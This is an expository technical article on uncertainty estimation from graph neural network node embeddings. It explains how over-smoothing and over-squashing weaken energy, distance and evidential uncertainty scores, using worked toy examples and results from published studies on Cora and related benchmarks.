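# Over-smoothing and Information Bottlenecks as Limits on Uncertainty Estimates from Graph Neural Network Embeddings

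## Node embeddings, logits and the uncertainty scores computed from them

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for items joined by links, such as papers that cite one another, users who follow one another, or atoms that share a bond. For each item, or node, the network computes a vector called an embedding by repeatedly mixing the node's features with those of its neighbours. It then turns the embedding into a prediction. The mixing usually improves the prediction but makes it harder to know how far to trust it. Most estimates of a network's uncertainty start from the embedding, and averaging an unusual node with ordinary neighbours can make its embedding look ordinary.

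A citation graph makes a convenient example, partly because much of the research uses one. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) tested their model on the citation graph Cora, among other benchmarks. Cora's nodes are 2,708 papers, its links are 5,429 citations and its classes are seven research topics. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it. Kipf and Welling trained the network on 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all, and had it predict topics for papers whose labels they withheld.

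### From a paper's words to its predicted topic

In the general form that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave it, one layer of message passing has two steps. Each node adds up a message from every neighbour, and an update function then combines that sum with the node's current vector to produce the next one. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the commonest instance and a very plain one, because each message is just the neighbour's vector times a fixed weight:

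$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(l)} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u^{(l)}}{\sqrt{d_v\, d_u}}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of paper $v$ after layer $l$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ contains the paper's word features. The set $N(v)$ contains its neighbours, and $d_v$ is their number plus one. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ is learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a paper and each of its neighbours have three citation links, every $d$ is 4 and every weight is 1/4, so the paper's own words supply only a quarter of the weight in its new vector. A second layer adds information from papers two links away.

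An affine map then turns the final embedding $z$ into one number per topic, $f = Wz + b$. These numbers are the logits. (In Kipf and Welling's two-layer network the output layer averages over neighbours as well, so a paper's logits already contain a share of its neighbours'.) Softmax turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices to raise the probability of the correct topic on the labelled papers.

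In a comparison in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached an accuracy of 0.80, while a two-layer network that did not use the graph reached 0.56. Gains of this kind depend on homophily. A graph is homophilic if linked nodes mostly share a class, as papers and the papers they cite tend to, and heterophilic if they mostly do not. Kipf and Welling cautioned that links need not encode similarity. Tolloso and Bacciu (2025) found in *Credal Graph Neural Networks* that homophily also strongly affects how well uncertainty estimates work. Most of the methods in this field assume that the graph is homophilic.

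### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network's prediction of a paper's topic can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. If a paper applies neural networks to genetics, and its words and citations fit two topics equally well, a thousand more labelled papers would not settle the matter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the training set had only two examples from a paper's subfield, more examples would reduce the uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the usual introduction to the distinction. The split is less clear-cut than these examples suggest, and Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* that recent work disputes whether two categories are enough.

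One standard way to put numbers on the two kinds needs several predictions for the same node, for instance from networks trained from different random starts. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, write it as

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;p)}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

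where $H$ is entropy, $\bar p$ is the average of the predictions and the last term, the mutual information, measures how much the predictions disagree. If two networks both give a paper probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the total is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average and hence the total are the same as before, but 0.37 of the 0.69 is now epistemic.

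### The scores, and how they come apart

A single network gives only one prediction per node, and the simplest scores use only that prediction's probabilities. Maximum probability, often called confidence, is the largest $p_k$; a low value means high uncertainty. Entropy is $H(p)$, as defined above. *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither score can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, because softmax output reflects only their total.

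The energy score goes one step back, to the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it for image classifiers:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

High energy counts as high epistemic uncertainty, and it can differ between nodes that have the same softmax probabilities. Suppose a network classifies papers into two topics and gives one paper logits (2, 0) and another (12, 10). Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so both papers get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the same confidence and entropy (0.37). Their energies are about −2.1 and −12.1, so by this measure the second paper has much lower epistemic uncertainty.

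In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on one set of photographs assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to an image from another dataset, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They attribute the difference in energy to training, which lowers energy on the training data. This argument weakens far from those data, where logits can become arbitrarily large. Energy's advantage was uneven even on images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, using energy meant accepting 33% of unfamiliar ones on average across six test sets, compared with 51% using confidence, but confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images better overall on two of the six sets.

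Distance and density scores are computed from the embedding itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of the Mahalanobis distance that measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average, scaled by how widely the training embeddings spread in each direction. A density score fits a probability distribution to the training embeddings and treats low density as high uncertainty. Both kinds of score can detect unusual embeddings that no logit-based score can. If embeddings have 64 numbers and there are seven topics, the affine map ignores at least 57 independent directions of the embedding space, and a paper could be very unusual along any of them and still have normal logits.

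Evidential methods have the network output a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities. Its parameters are $\alpha_k = 1 + e_k$, where the evidence $e_k \ge 0$ works like a count of examples of class $k$. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. With two classes, evidence of (6, 0) and evidence of (69, 9) both give the first class a probability of 0.875, but $\alpha_0$ is 8 in the first case and 80 in the second. *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities as aleatoric uncertainty and $-\alpha_0$ as epistemic uncertainty.

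Energy and evidence are closely related. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) showed in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* that exponentiated logits can serve as Dirichlet parameters, in which case energy is the negative log of their sum. For the two papers above, the sums would be about 8 and about 185,000. Whether this difference reflects anything about how much the network learned from similar papers is an empirical question.

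### How researchers test the scores

No dataset includes the true uncertainty of its nodes, which is why, according to Wang and colleagues, the field relies on indirect tests. The most common test mixes out-of-distribution nodes (nodes unlike those in training) with familiar ones and checks whether the uncertainty score separates them. Researchers usually measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random out-of-distribution input above a random familiar one (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). Guessing gives 50%, and a value well below 50% means that the score usually ranks the familiar input as more uncertain.

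One of the two main ways researchers produce unfamiliar nodes on graphs is a leave-out-class test. For example, they withhold all labels for two of Cora's seven topics, train on the other five, and check whether papers on the two missing topics get higher uncertainty. Stadler and colleagues left the withheld papers in the graph during training, without labels. Fuchsgruber and colleagues argue that this leaks information, and in their main experiments they removed the papers and their links until test time.

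Feature noise replaces the word features of randomly chosen papers with random numbers and leaves the links unchanged. Fuchsgruber and colleagues use three strengths. Near noise marks words as present at a rate fitted to the dataset, a stronger version marks each word as present with probability one half, and far noise draws every feature from a Gaussian, which produces values that word features cannot take. On Cora, the middle setting would give a paper about 700 of the 1,433 words. Stadler and colleagues, who introduced that setting for this purpose, called it a small perturbation, so "near" and "far" may not mean the same thing in different publications.

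The two tests also differ in how mixing in neighbours affects the signal. Papers on a missing topic mostly cite each other, so mixing can strengthen the signal. A paper with scrambled words has normal neighbours, so mixing tends to weaken it. It isn't obvious that a score should flag such a paper, since the network may still recover the right topic from the citations, as Stadler and colleagues observe.

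Misclassification detection instead tests whether the score is higher on nodes that the network gets wrong. Stadler et al. and Fuchsgruber et al. both found that aleatoric scores are better at this than epistemic ones, which is unsurprising if most mistakes are confusions between overlapping topics.

The remaining measures evaluate the predicted probabilities. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. According to Wang and colleagues, graph networks tend to be under-confident, meaning their accuracy exceeds their confidence. Negative log-likelihood is $-\log p$ of the correct class, which is 0.13 if a paper's correct topic got probability 0.88 and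 2.13 if it got 0.12. Both measures depend only on the probabilities, which are the same for logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10). Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a network's energy scores are informative.

### Why detecting unfamiliar nodes is only a proxy

Out-of-distribution detection is an intuitive test of epistemic uncertainty, but it may not measure uncertainty that more data could reduce, which is how epistemic uncertainty is defined. The intuition is that an input from a distribution absent from training is the prototypical case of ignorance, as *probly* (2026), which benchmarks many uncertainty methods, argues. Li and colleagues imagine a classifier with unlimited data on its own classes. Its epistemic uncertainty would shrink to nothing, but inputs from other classes would still exist. Chen and colleagues classify out-of-distribution uncertainty as epistemic but also say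 that more data alone does not mitigate it, which seems to conflict with the definition.

Paplhám and colleagues show exactly how detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from estimating epistemic uncertainty. The best possible score for detection is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, how likely an input is among unfamiliar data relative to familiar data, which doesn't depend on labels. They define epistemic uncertainty as the model's excess error over the best possible predictor, and measured it on images that many people had labelled. They ranked fourteen methods on both tasks. The two rankings were almost unrelated on one image set, CIFAR-10H (correlations of 0.18 for near and 0.04 for far unfamiliar images), but more closely related on a set of faces (0.64 and 0.47). Detection performance is therefore sometimes a passable proxy for how well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty,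 but one can't tell in advance when.

Meneghini and colleagues tested nine evidential graph models on PubMed, another citation network. The epistemic score was the best detector of Gaussian noise for all nine, but the aleatoric or total score was better at detecting left-out classes for six. One model's epistemic score had an AUROC of 100% on Gaussian noise, 50% on left-out classes and 29% on milder noise. Given such different results, it is doubtful that the score measures a single quantity that could be called "what the model does not know".

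Detection is still a reasonable test for locating lost information. A high AUROC shows that something in the embedding distinguishes the unfamiliar nodes and that the score depends on it. A low AUROC is more ambiguous, because the information may have been lost at any of several points. Over-smoothing makes the embeddings of different nodes more alike as message passing repeats. Over-squashing weakens the influence of distant nodes, because information from ever more of them has to fit into a vector of fixed size. Training, with or without a graph, can discard information that does not help predict the label.

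Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably miss anomalies in features that are irrelevant to the task, because the embedding is unlikely to encode them. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested on dogs. The training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats. The embeddings of the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 54%.

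Li and colleagues also separated errors caused by information missing from the embedding from errors caused by scores that don't use the information there. They trained a simple classifier directly on embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, and treated its remaining error as the part that no embedding-based score could avoid. On a hard test set, that error stayed above 5% even for the largest model they tried. But the best practical scores did clearly worse than this classifier, and restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so much of the information those scores missed was still in the embedding.

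## Over-smoothing: what repeated averaging does to an unusual node

A graph of three papers is enough to show how averaging hides an unusual node. Citation links connect paper a to b and b to c. Each paper has a single number instead of 1,433 word features, and each layer replaces that number with the plain average over the paper and its neighbours, with no learned weights. Paper a is unusual and starts at 10, while b and c start at the normal value, 0.

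| Layers | a | b | c | Gap between a and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.33 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.17 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.47 | 2.87 | 2.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.01 | 2.86 | 2.70 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 0 |

After one layer, a has (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and b has (10 + 0 + 0)/3 = 3.33. Paper c still has 0, because it is two links away from a. The gap between a and c halves at every layer, because each of them averages its own value with b's.

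After averaging, a score that measures distance from the normal value can understate how unusual node a is and make node b, then node c, look unusual although they are normal. A detector that flags every value above 3 would flag node a before any averaging, nodes a and b after one layer, only node a after two to five layers, and no nodes from the sixth layer on.

### When averaging harms a score and when it helps

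So far the example shows only that a fixed threshold fails. Paper a has the highest value at every depth, so the score always ranks it above b and c, and the AUROC stays at 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when a layer shrinks all distances by the same factor.

Averaging hasn't destroyed the information either. The averaging matrix of this graph has eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/6, so any starting values are a sum of three patterns, and each layer multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue. None of the eigenvalues is zero, so the values of all three papers together still determine the input. In practice, recovering the input soon becomes hard, because after ten layers it means multiplying one pattern by 1,024 and another by about 60 million, and single-precision numbers have only about seven digits. Most uncertainty scores use one node's embedding at a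 time, and one paper's value can't determine the input at any precision. After one layer, b has 3.33 whether the 10 started at a, b or c, and it would also have 3.33 if all three papers had started at 3.33.

Averaging harms a ranking when it shrinks the difference between unusual and normal nodes by more than it shrinks the variation among normal ones. Suppose every paper has three neighbours, and each layer gives a weight of 1/4 to the paper and to each neighbour. Values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for normal papers and around 2 for unusual ones. Before averaging, the AUROC is 92%. If an unusual paper has three normal neighbours, one layer reduces its expected value from 2 to 0.5 but reduces the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.5, and the AUROC against normal papers elsewhere in the graph drops to 76%. Against the paper's own neighbours it is 50%, because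 each of them now also has an expected value of 0.5.

If the three neighbours are unusual too, the expected value stays at 2 while the scatter still halves, and the AUROC rises to 99.8%. The same layer can therefore lower the AUROC in a feature-noise test and raise it in a leave-out-class test.

The second effect is also why some averaging improves accuracy. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) separates a useful denoising effect, which makes nodes of the same class more alike, from a harmful mixing effect, which makes different classes more alike. On random graphs with two communities, over-smoothing begins once mixing outweighs denoising. In sufficiently dense graphs of $N$ nodes, this happens after on the order of $\log N/\log\log N$ layers, which grows very slowly with $N$.

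In *Not too little, not too much*, Keriven (2022) proved for two simple models that a limited amount of plain averaging lowers the prediction error before further averaging raises it. In the classification model, each community contracts faster than the communities merge. Keriven also plotted the features of Cora and of Citeseer, another citation graph, after 0, 10 and 500 rounds. The features of papers with the same label first moved closer together, and a linear regression on them improved, but eventually the features of all the papers collapsed to a single point.

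In Keriven's regression model, averaging shrinks the data proportionally most along the directions in which they vary least. On a large graph, one round of averaging keeps about 81% of the variance along a direction with variance 9 and 25% along a direction with variance 1. This helps if the labels depend mainly on the high-variance directions, but it may not help an uncertainty score. Mahalanobis distance, for example, gives the most weight to deviations along directions where normal nodes vary little, and neither of Keriven's proofs covers that use.

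### The limit and the speed of approach

On any connected graph, repeated plain averaging with self-links drives every node to the same value, an average of the starting values weighted by each node's number of links, counting the self-link. In the path the weights are 2, 3 and 2, so every node approaches 10 × 2/7 = 2.86. A GCN divides by $\sqrt{d_v d_u}$ instead, and its averaging step converges to values proportional to $\sqrt{d_v}$. For the path these are 2.86, 3.50 and 2.86. Their relative sizes depend on how many links each paper has, not on which paper started at 10.

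The usual measure of how close a network is to this limit is the Dirichlet energy, which is unrelated to the energy score computed from logits. Cai and Wang (2020), in *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, define it for a GCN as

$$E(H) = \sum_{(u,v)} \left\| \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_u}} - \frac{h_v}{\sqrt{d_v}} \right\|^2$$

where $H$ contains the embeddings of all nodes and the sum counts each link once. With GCN averaging, the path starts at an energy of 50, which falls to 6.9 after one layer and 1.6 after two.

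Cai and Wang bound the energy by following it through the three steps of a layer. Averaging multiplies it by at most $\bar\lambda = (1-\lambda)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, the identity matrix minus the GCN's averaging matrix. Multiplication by the weights raises it by at most a factor $s$, the square of the largest singular value, meaning the most that the weight matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU cannot raise it at all. After $l$ layers, therefore,

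$$E(H^{(l)}) \le (s\bar\lambda)^l\, E(H^{(0)})$$

and the energy falls exponentially towards zero if $s\bar\lambda < 1$. (The formula for $\bar\lambda$ assumes that the averaging matrix has no negative eigenvalue larger in size than $1-\lambda$. If it has one, that eigenvalue sets the rate.) In the path $\bar\lambda$ is 1/4, so decay is certain if the weights stretch no vector by a factor of two or more.

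The proof works for ReLU and Leaky ReLU, and extends to other common activations only if all nodes have the same number of links. It also requires small weights, a condition that Cai and Wang concede may be too strong. With larger weights, the bound no longer guarantees any decay.

A small $\lambda$ makes the decay slow, and Cai and Wang mention that Cora and Citeseer have many eigenvalues near zero. These belong to patterns that averaging barely changes, such as a difference between two groups of papers with few links between them. Much of the difference between a single odd paper and its normal neighbours sits at larger eigenvalues, where averaging removes it quickly. On such a graph, a paper's oddness can fade within a layer or two, long before the topics merge.

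### Why effective rank tracks accuracy better

Dirichlet energy depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a layer divides every embedding by ten, the energy falls a hundredfold, but the ranking of distances stays the same. The energy can also hold steady while embeddings become more alike relative to their size. If each layer applied to the path doubles all values after averaging, the gap between a and c stays at 10 and the energy settles at 25. After ten layers, both papers have values above 2,900, so the gap is small by comparison. Cai and Wang call "over-smoothing" a misnomer for what they prove, because they bound the energy without dividing by the size of the embeddings.

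Zhang, Deidda and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, propose the effective rank instead. It estimates how many independent directions the embeddings occupy. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and $p_k$ is the share of $\sigma_k$ in their sum,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

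Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while values of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.1. Multiplying all embeddings by a nonzero constant doesn't change the effective rank. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the numerical rank, a closely related measure, converges to 1 in a GCN without activation functions, however large the weights are, under mild conditions on random weights.

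Their main experiment used seven datasets to train GCNs and graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. They trained a separate network at each of eight depths from 2 to 24 layers and correlated accuracy with the logarithm of each measure. The average correlation was 0.91 for effective rank, 0.84 for numerical rank and −0.72 for Dirichlet energy. The energy therefore tended to rise as accuracy fell, whereas over-smoothing should make it fall. Dividing the energy by the size of the embeddings raised the correlation to only 0.40.

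These correlations don't show that low rank causes low accuracy, since a network that fails to train for some other reason might also have low-rank embeddings. A low rank also doesn't mean that an unusual node has become indistinguishable from the rest. One of the paper's toy examples has 50 points in a plane, 49 on one line and one off it. Zhang and colleagues count this as over-smoothed, and its effective rank is 1.36, compared with 1.99 for evenly scattered points. Yet a detector that measures distance from the line would find the odd point. Effective rank describes the whole set of embeddings, so one node among thousands barely affects it.

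*Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* (2025) instead keeps Dirichlet energy as one of a larger family of similarity measures. Under the new measures, attention-based networks over-smooth too.

### Networks that do not over-smooth

Cai and Wang's bound does not settle what happens when the weights are large. Epping, René and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth*, studied GCNs with random weights in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The embeddings then follow a Gaussian process, which here means a joint Gaussian distribution over all nodes whose covariance matrix can be computed layer by layer. They started from the state in which all nodes have the same embedding and asked whether a tiny difference between nodes would shrink or grow. Averaging shrinks the difference, while random weights with a larger variance stretch it. Above a critical variance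 the difference grows, and the distances between nodes settle at fixed values that are not all zero.

On synthetic graphs with two communities, such networks still did better than chance with more than 1,000 layers. On Cora, with a variance slightly above the critical value of about 1, accuracy rose with depth up to 100 layers and matched that of Kipf and Welling's original network.

The hundred layers mix less than a hundred ordinary GCN layers would. The averaging rule that Epping and colleagues use gives each neighbour a weight below 1/168, because the most-linked paper in Cora has 168 links. At their setting, a paper with three links keeps about 98.4% of its own vector at each layer. Ignoring weight matrices and activations, about 20% would remain after 100 layers, close to the 25% that remains after one ordinary GCN layer. Epping and colleagues suspect that this rule is partly why the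 network needs so many layers.

The distances at which the nodes finally settle depend on the graph and the network's settings, not on the input features, which is a more serious limitation for uncertainty estimates. A very deep network of this kind can still separate communities, but it would give a paper the same embedding distribution whether its words were real or scrambled. A Gaussian process supplies a variance for each prediction, which would be a natural uncertainty estimate, but the experiments report only prediction error and accuracy.

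### Is the problem overstated?

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, argue that researchers have blamed averaging for a fault that any badly initialised deep network can have. They built GCNs and GATs with 128 layers, removed individual steps, and tracked how similar the embeddings became. With only weights and ReLU, the differences between embeddings shrank about as fast as in the full network. With only averaging, they shrank far more slowly. The embeddings were shrinking to the zero vector within the first few layers, which they call zero-collapse. This makes gradients vanish, so the network can't learn. They point to a default weight initialisation, common in graph software, that suits ReLU poorly.

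The experiment is good evidence that earlier work confused two phenomena, particularly where it relied on measures that go to zero whenever the embeddings do. Zhang and colleagues agree that small initial weights explain much of the reported decay in untrained networks. They disagree that averaging is harmless, because in their theorem the rank collapses at any weight scale. Uniform shrinkage towards zero would not in itself change a ranking of distances, but the failure to train does damage it.

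Park and colleagues then gave every node in a dataset the same feature vector, so the input was completely smoothed from the start. GCNs trained on it kept at least 91.3% of their usual accuracy on all five datasets, while GATs and networks without a graph failed. A GCN can recover from identical embeddings because its averaging weights depend on how many links each node has, which makes the embeddings differ again after one layer. But we can learn little about feature anomalies from accuracy, because these GCNs were nearly as accurate as usual on inputs that contained no information about individual nodes' features.

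Park and colleagues trained GCNs of up to 1,024 layers without the usual loss of accuracy, using skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate of the embeddings. Accuracy on many datasets was still highest with few layers, but more layers improved it on Squirrel, Chameleon and the large citation graph ogbn-arxiv.

In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) also think the problem is overstated, but they are less hopeful about depth. They tuned and trained a plain GCN and three remedies on seven datasets, with 2 to 64 layers. PairNorm rescales the embeddings to keep the total distance between nodes steady. GCNII adds a share of the initial embedding back at every layer. Gradient gating learns how fast each part of an embedding changes. The table gives some of their accuracies in percent.

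| Dataset | Network | 2 layers | 8 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 77.1 | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| Cora | GCN with PairNorm | 69.6 | 60.4 | 38.5 |
| Cora | GCNII | 76.3 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| PubMed | GCN | 87.7 | 83.0 | 40.5 |
| PubMed | GCN with PairNorm | 87.9 | 85.8 | 80.2 |
| PubMed | GCNII | 88.3 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Roman-Empire | GCN | 41.5 | 18.7 | 14.6 |
| Roman-Empire | GCN with PairNorm | 37.3 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
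| Roman-Empire | GCNII | 56.9 | 61.0 | 58.0 |

GCNII prevents the collapse, but the extra depth gains it almost nothing on the two citation graphs. Going from two layers to 64 leaves its accuracy unchanged on Cora, where the plain two-layer GCN does better, and raises it by only 0.3 points on PubMed. Kormann and colleagues suspect that distant nodes are often simply uninformative. If papers eight links away have nothing to do with a paper's topic, mixing them in adds noise, and accuracy falls even though the embeddings remain distinct. On Roman-Empire and on Photo, a graph of products, accuracy did fall before the angles between embeddings closed. (The paper makes a parallel case about over-squashing.)

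Their further claim that accuracy and over-smoothing are mostly uncorrelated is weaker. They measured over-smoothing by Dirichlet energy and by the average angle between nearby nodes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a similar angle measure had an average correlation with accuracy of only 0.16, compared with 0.91 for effective rank, so the choice of measure could explain the disagreement. The finding that the remedies rarely improve on a shallow network doesn't depend on any such measure. The clearest exception is Roman-Empire, a heterophilic graph on which a four-layer GCNII reaches 65.1%. But GCNII already leads by 15 points with two layers, which suggests that most of the gain comes from keeping a node's own input rather than from added depth.

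There is therefore a fairly strong case that over-smoothing matters little for accuracy on common benchmarks, where two layers are often enough and 64 are unnecessary. That case doesn't extend to uncertainty. In the four-paper average above, the first layer halves an odd paper's signal-to-noise ratio, and the shallow networks that Kormann and colleagues recommend also have that layer. Neither study tests an uncertainty score.

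### Residual connections, normalisation and separate propagation

Residual connections carry earlier embeddings past the averaging step, and their effect depends on which embeddings they carry. If every layer of the path takes half of its output from the new average and half from the previous layer, the gap between a and c still goes to zero, but it shrinks by a quarter per layer instead of a half. *Universal Deep GNNs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the general reason. A route from input to output either averages or skips at each layer, so the number of averagings follows a binomial distribution, and routes near the middle of that distribution dominate the result. With 64 layers, most routes contain around 32 averagings.

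Connecting each layer back to the original input keeps paper a distinct at any depth, but b and c remain contaminated by a's value. If each layer takes 80% of its output from the new average and 20% from the starting values, the three papers settle at 4.90, 2.35 and 1.57. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* examines this kind of residual connection, known as personalised PageRank. It helped at greater depth, but networks that use it still did best when shallow, and ordinary graph convolution did better on certain graphs.

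Other theoretical work is more favourable to residual connections. *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks* (2025) proves that, without them, differences between nodes vanish relative to the size of the embeddings. In its experiments, deep GCNs with residual connections trained better and were more accurate than those without. The proof assumes each layer's weights are independent draws from one distribution, which may not hold after training. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) proves for a random-graph model that a network needs residual connections to benefit from more depth. All of these works judge residual connections by accuracy or embedding similarity, and none tests uncertainty estimates.

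Normalisation rescales embeddings between layers. PairNorm subtracts the mean from all nodes and multiplies the result by a common factor, which can keep the values in a range where training works. PairNorm preserves the order of distances, so the step by itself does not change AUROC. If averaging has already reduced an odd paper's deviation to the level of the noise, PairNorm magnifies the deviation and the noise by the same factor.

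*From Local to Global* (Huang, Villar and colleagues, 2022) introduces a stronger normalisation, PowerEmbed, which makes the columns of the embedding matrix independent of each other after every averaging step, so they can't all converge to the same pattern. With $k$ columns, the embeddings converge to the $k$ patterns that averaging shrinks least. For two equal communities with dense links, the pattern that shrinks least is nearly constant, and the next is positive on one community and negative on the other. Ordinary averaging would eventually lose this second pattern, which is needed for classification.

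The final patterns depend only on the graph, so an unusual feature is absent from the last layer here too. PowerEmbed preserves it by passing the embeddings of every layer, including the input, to the classifier. An uncertainty score could use those embeddings, but Huang and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Kormann and colleagues all evaluated normalisation only by accuracy. *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (2024), a theoretical study of a modified averaging step on random graphs with two communities, also measures success by classification. In that study, extra steps improve classification up to a point and then neither help nor harm.

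**Separating propagation from feature learning** means averaging many times without a new weight matrix at each step. The simplest version computes $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^L X W)$, where $X$ contains the input features, $\hat A$ is the GCN's averaging matrix and $W$ is a single weight matrix. *Towards Deeper Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports that one such design did not lose accuracy on Citeseer and PubMed when made deeper. Kelesis, Fotakis and Paliouras (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Embedding Norms and Singular Values to Oversmoothing*, recommend using some weight matrices, but fewer than averaging steps. They also found that networks can't learn when embeddings are close to zero, but that small angles between classes are enough for learning when embeddings are large. This fits Park and colleagues' diagnosis of zero-collapse.

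Kelesis and colleagues, who also judged networks by accuracy, did find a task on which deep networks beat shallow ones. In their "cold start" setting, only the labelled nodes have features, so information has to travel some distance to reach the rest.

Separation makes training easier but doesn't change the averaging. Ten rounds of averaging with $\hat A$ dilute an unusual paper's features equally whether one weight matrix follows or ten. The outcome could differ if the network estimated uncertainty before averaging and then propagated the estimate. Stadler and colleagues built Graph Posterior Network this way and tested its uncertainty estimates. *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (2022) measured how depth affects calibration, but in plain GCNs and GATs.

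## Over-squashing: distant information compressed into one vector

Over-squashing loses information when a node depends on many others several links away and their information has to pass through a few embeddings of fixed size. It differs from over-smoothing, which spreads a node's value until it no longer stands out. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2020) introduced the idea of over-squashing, along with a test on binary trees.

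A binary tree of depth 5 has a root, two branches below every node except the leaves, and 32 leaves, which makes 63 nodes. As in the three-paper example, each node has a single number and each layer takes plain averages. The root averages three values, its own and its children's. Every node between the root and the leaves averages four: its own, its parent's and its two children's. A leaf's value needs five layers to reach the root, and in five layers it can get there only by the direct route, so its weight is

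$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{768}$$

All 32 leaves together have a weight of 1/24, or about 4%, while the root's own starting value keeps about 12%. (Without self-links one leaf's weight would be 1/162, by a formula that Giraldo, Skianis and colleagues (2023) give in *On the Trade-off between Over-smoothing and Over-squashing*.)

Now suppose the starting values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one leaf starts at 10, far outside the normal range. After five layers, that leaf has moved the root's value by 0.013, while ordinary variation gives the root's value a standard deviation of 0.26. A score computed from the root's value would separate trees that have such a leaf from trees that don't with an AUROC of 51%. As more layers are added, the leaf's weight approaches 2/187, about eight times its weight after five layers, but all nodes in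 the tree also converge to the same value.

### The sensitivity bound

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, proved a general limit on how much one node can influence another:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_v^{(m)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} \right\| \le (c_\sigma w p)^m \,(S^m)_{vu}, \qquad S = c_r I + c_a A$$

The left side is the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of node $v$'s embedding after $m$ layers with respect to node $u$'s input features. On the right, $c_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU), $w$ is the largest entry in any weight matrix, and $p$ is the width, the number of entries in an embedding. The matrix $A$ contains the weights applied to each node's neighbours, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $c_r$ and $c_a$ set how much a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors contribute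 to its update. The entry $(S^m)_{vu}$ is the sum of the weights of all $m$-step routes between the two nodes. With the tree's averaging matrix as $S$, this entry is 1/768 for the root and a leaf.

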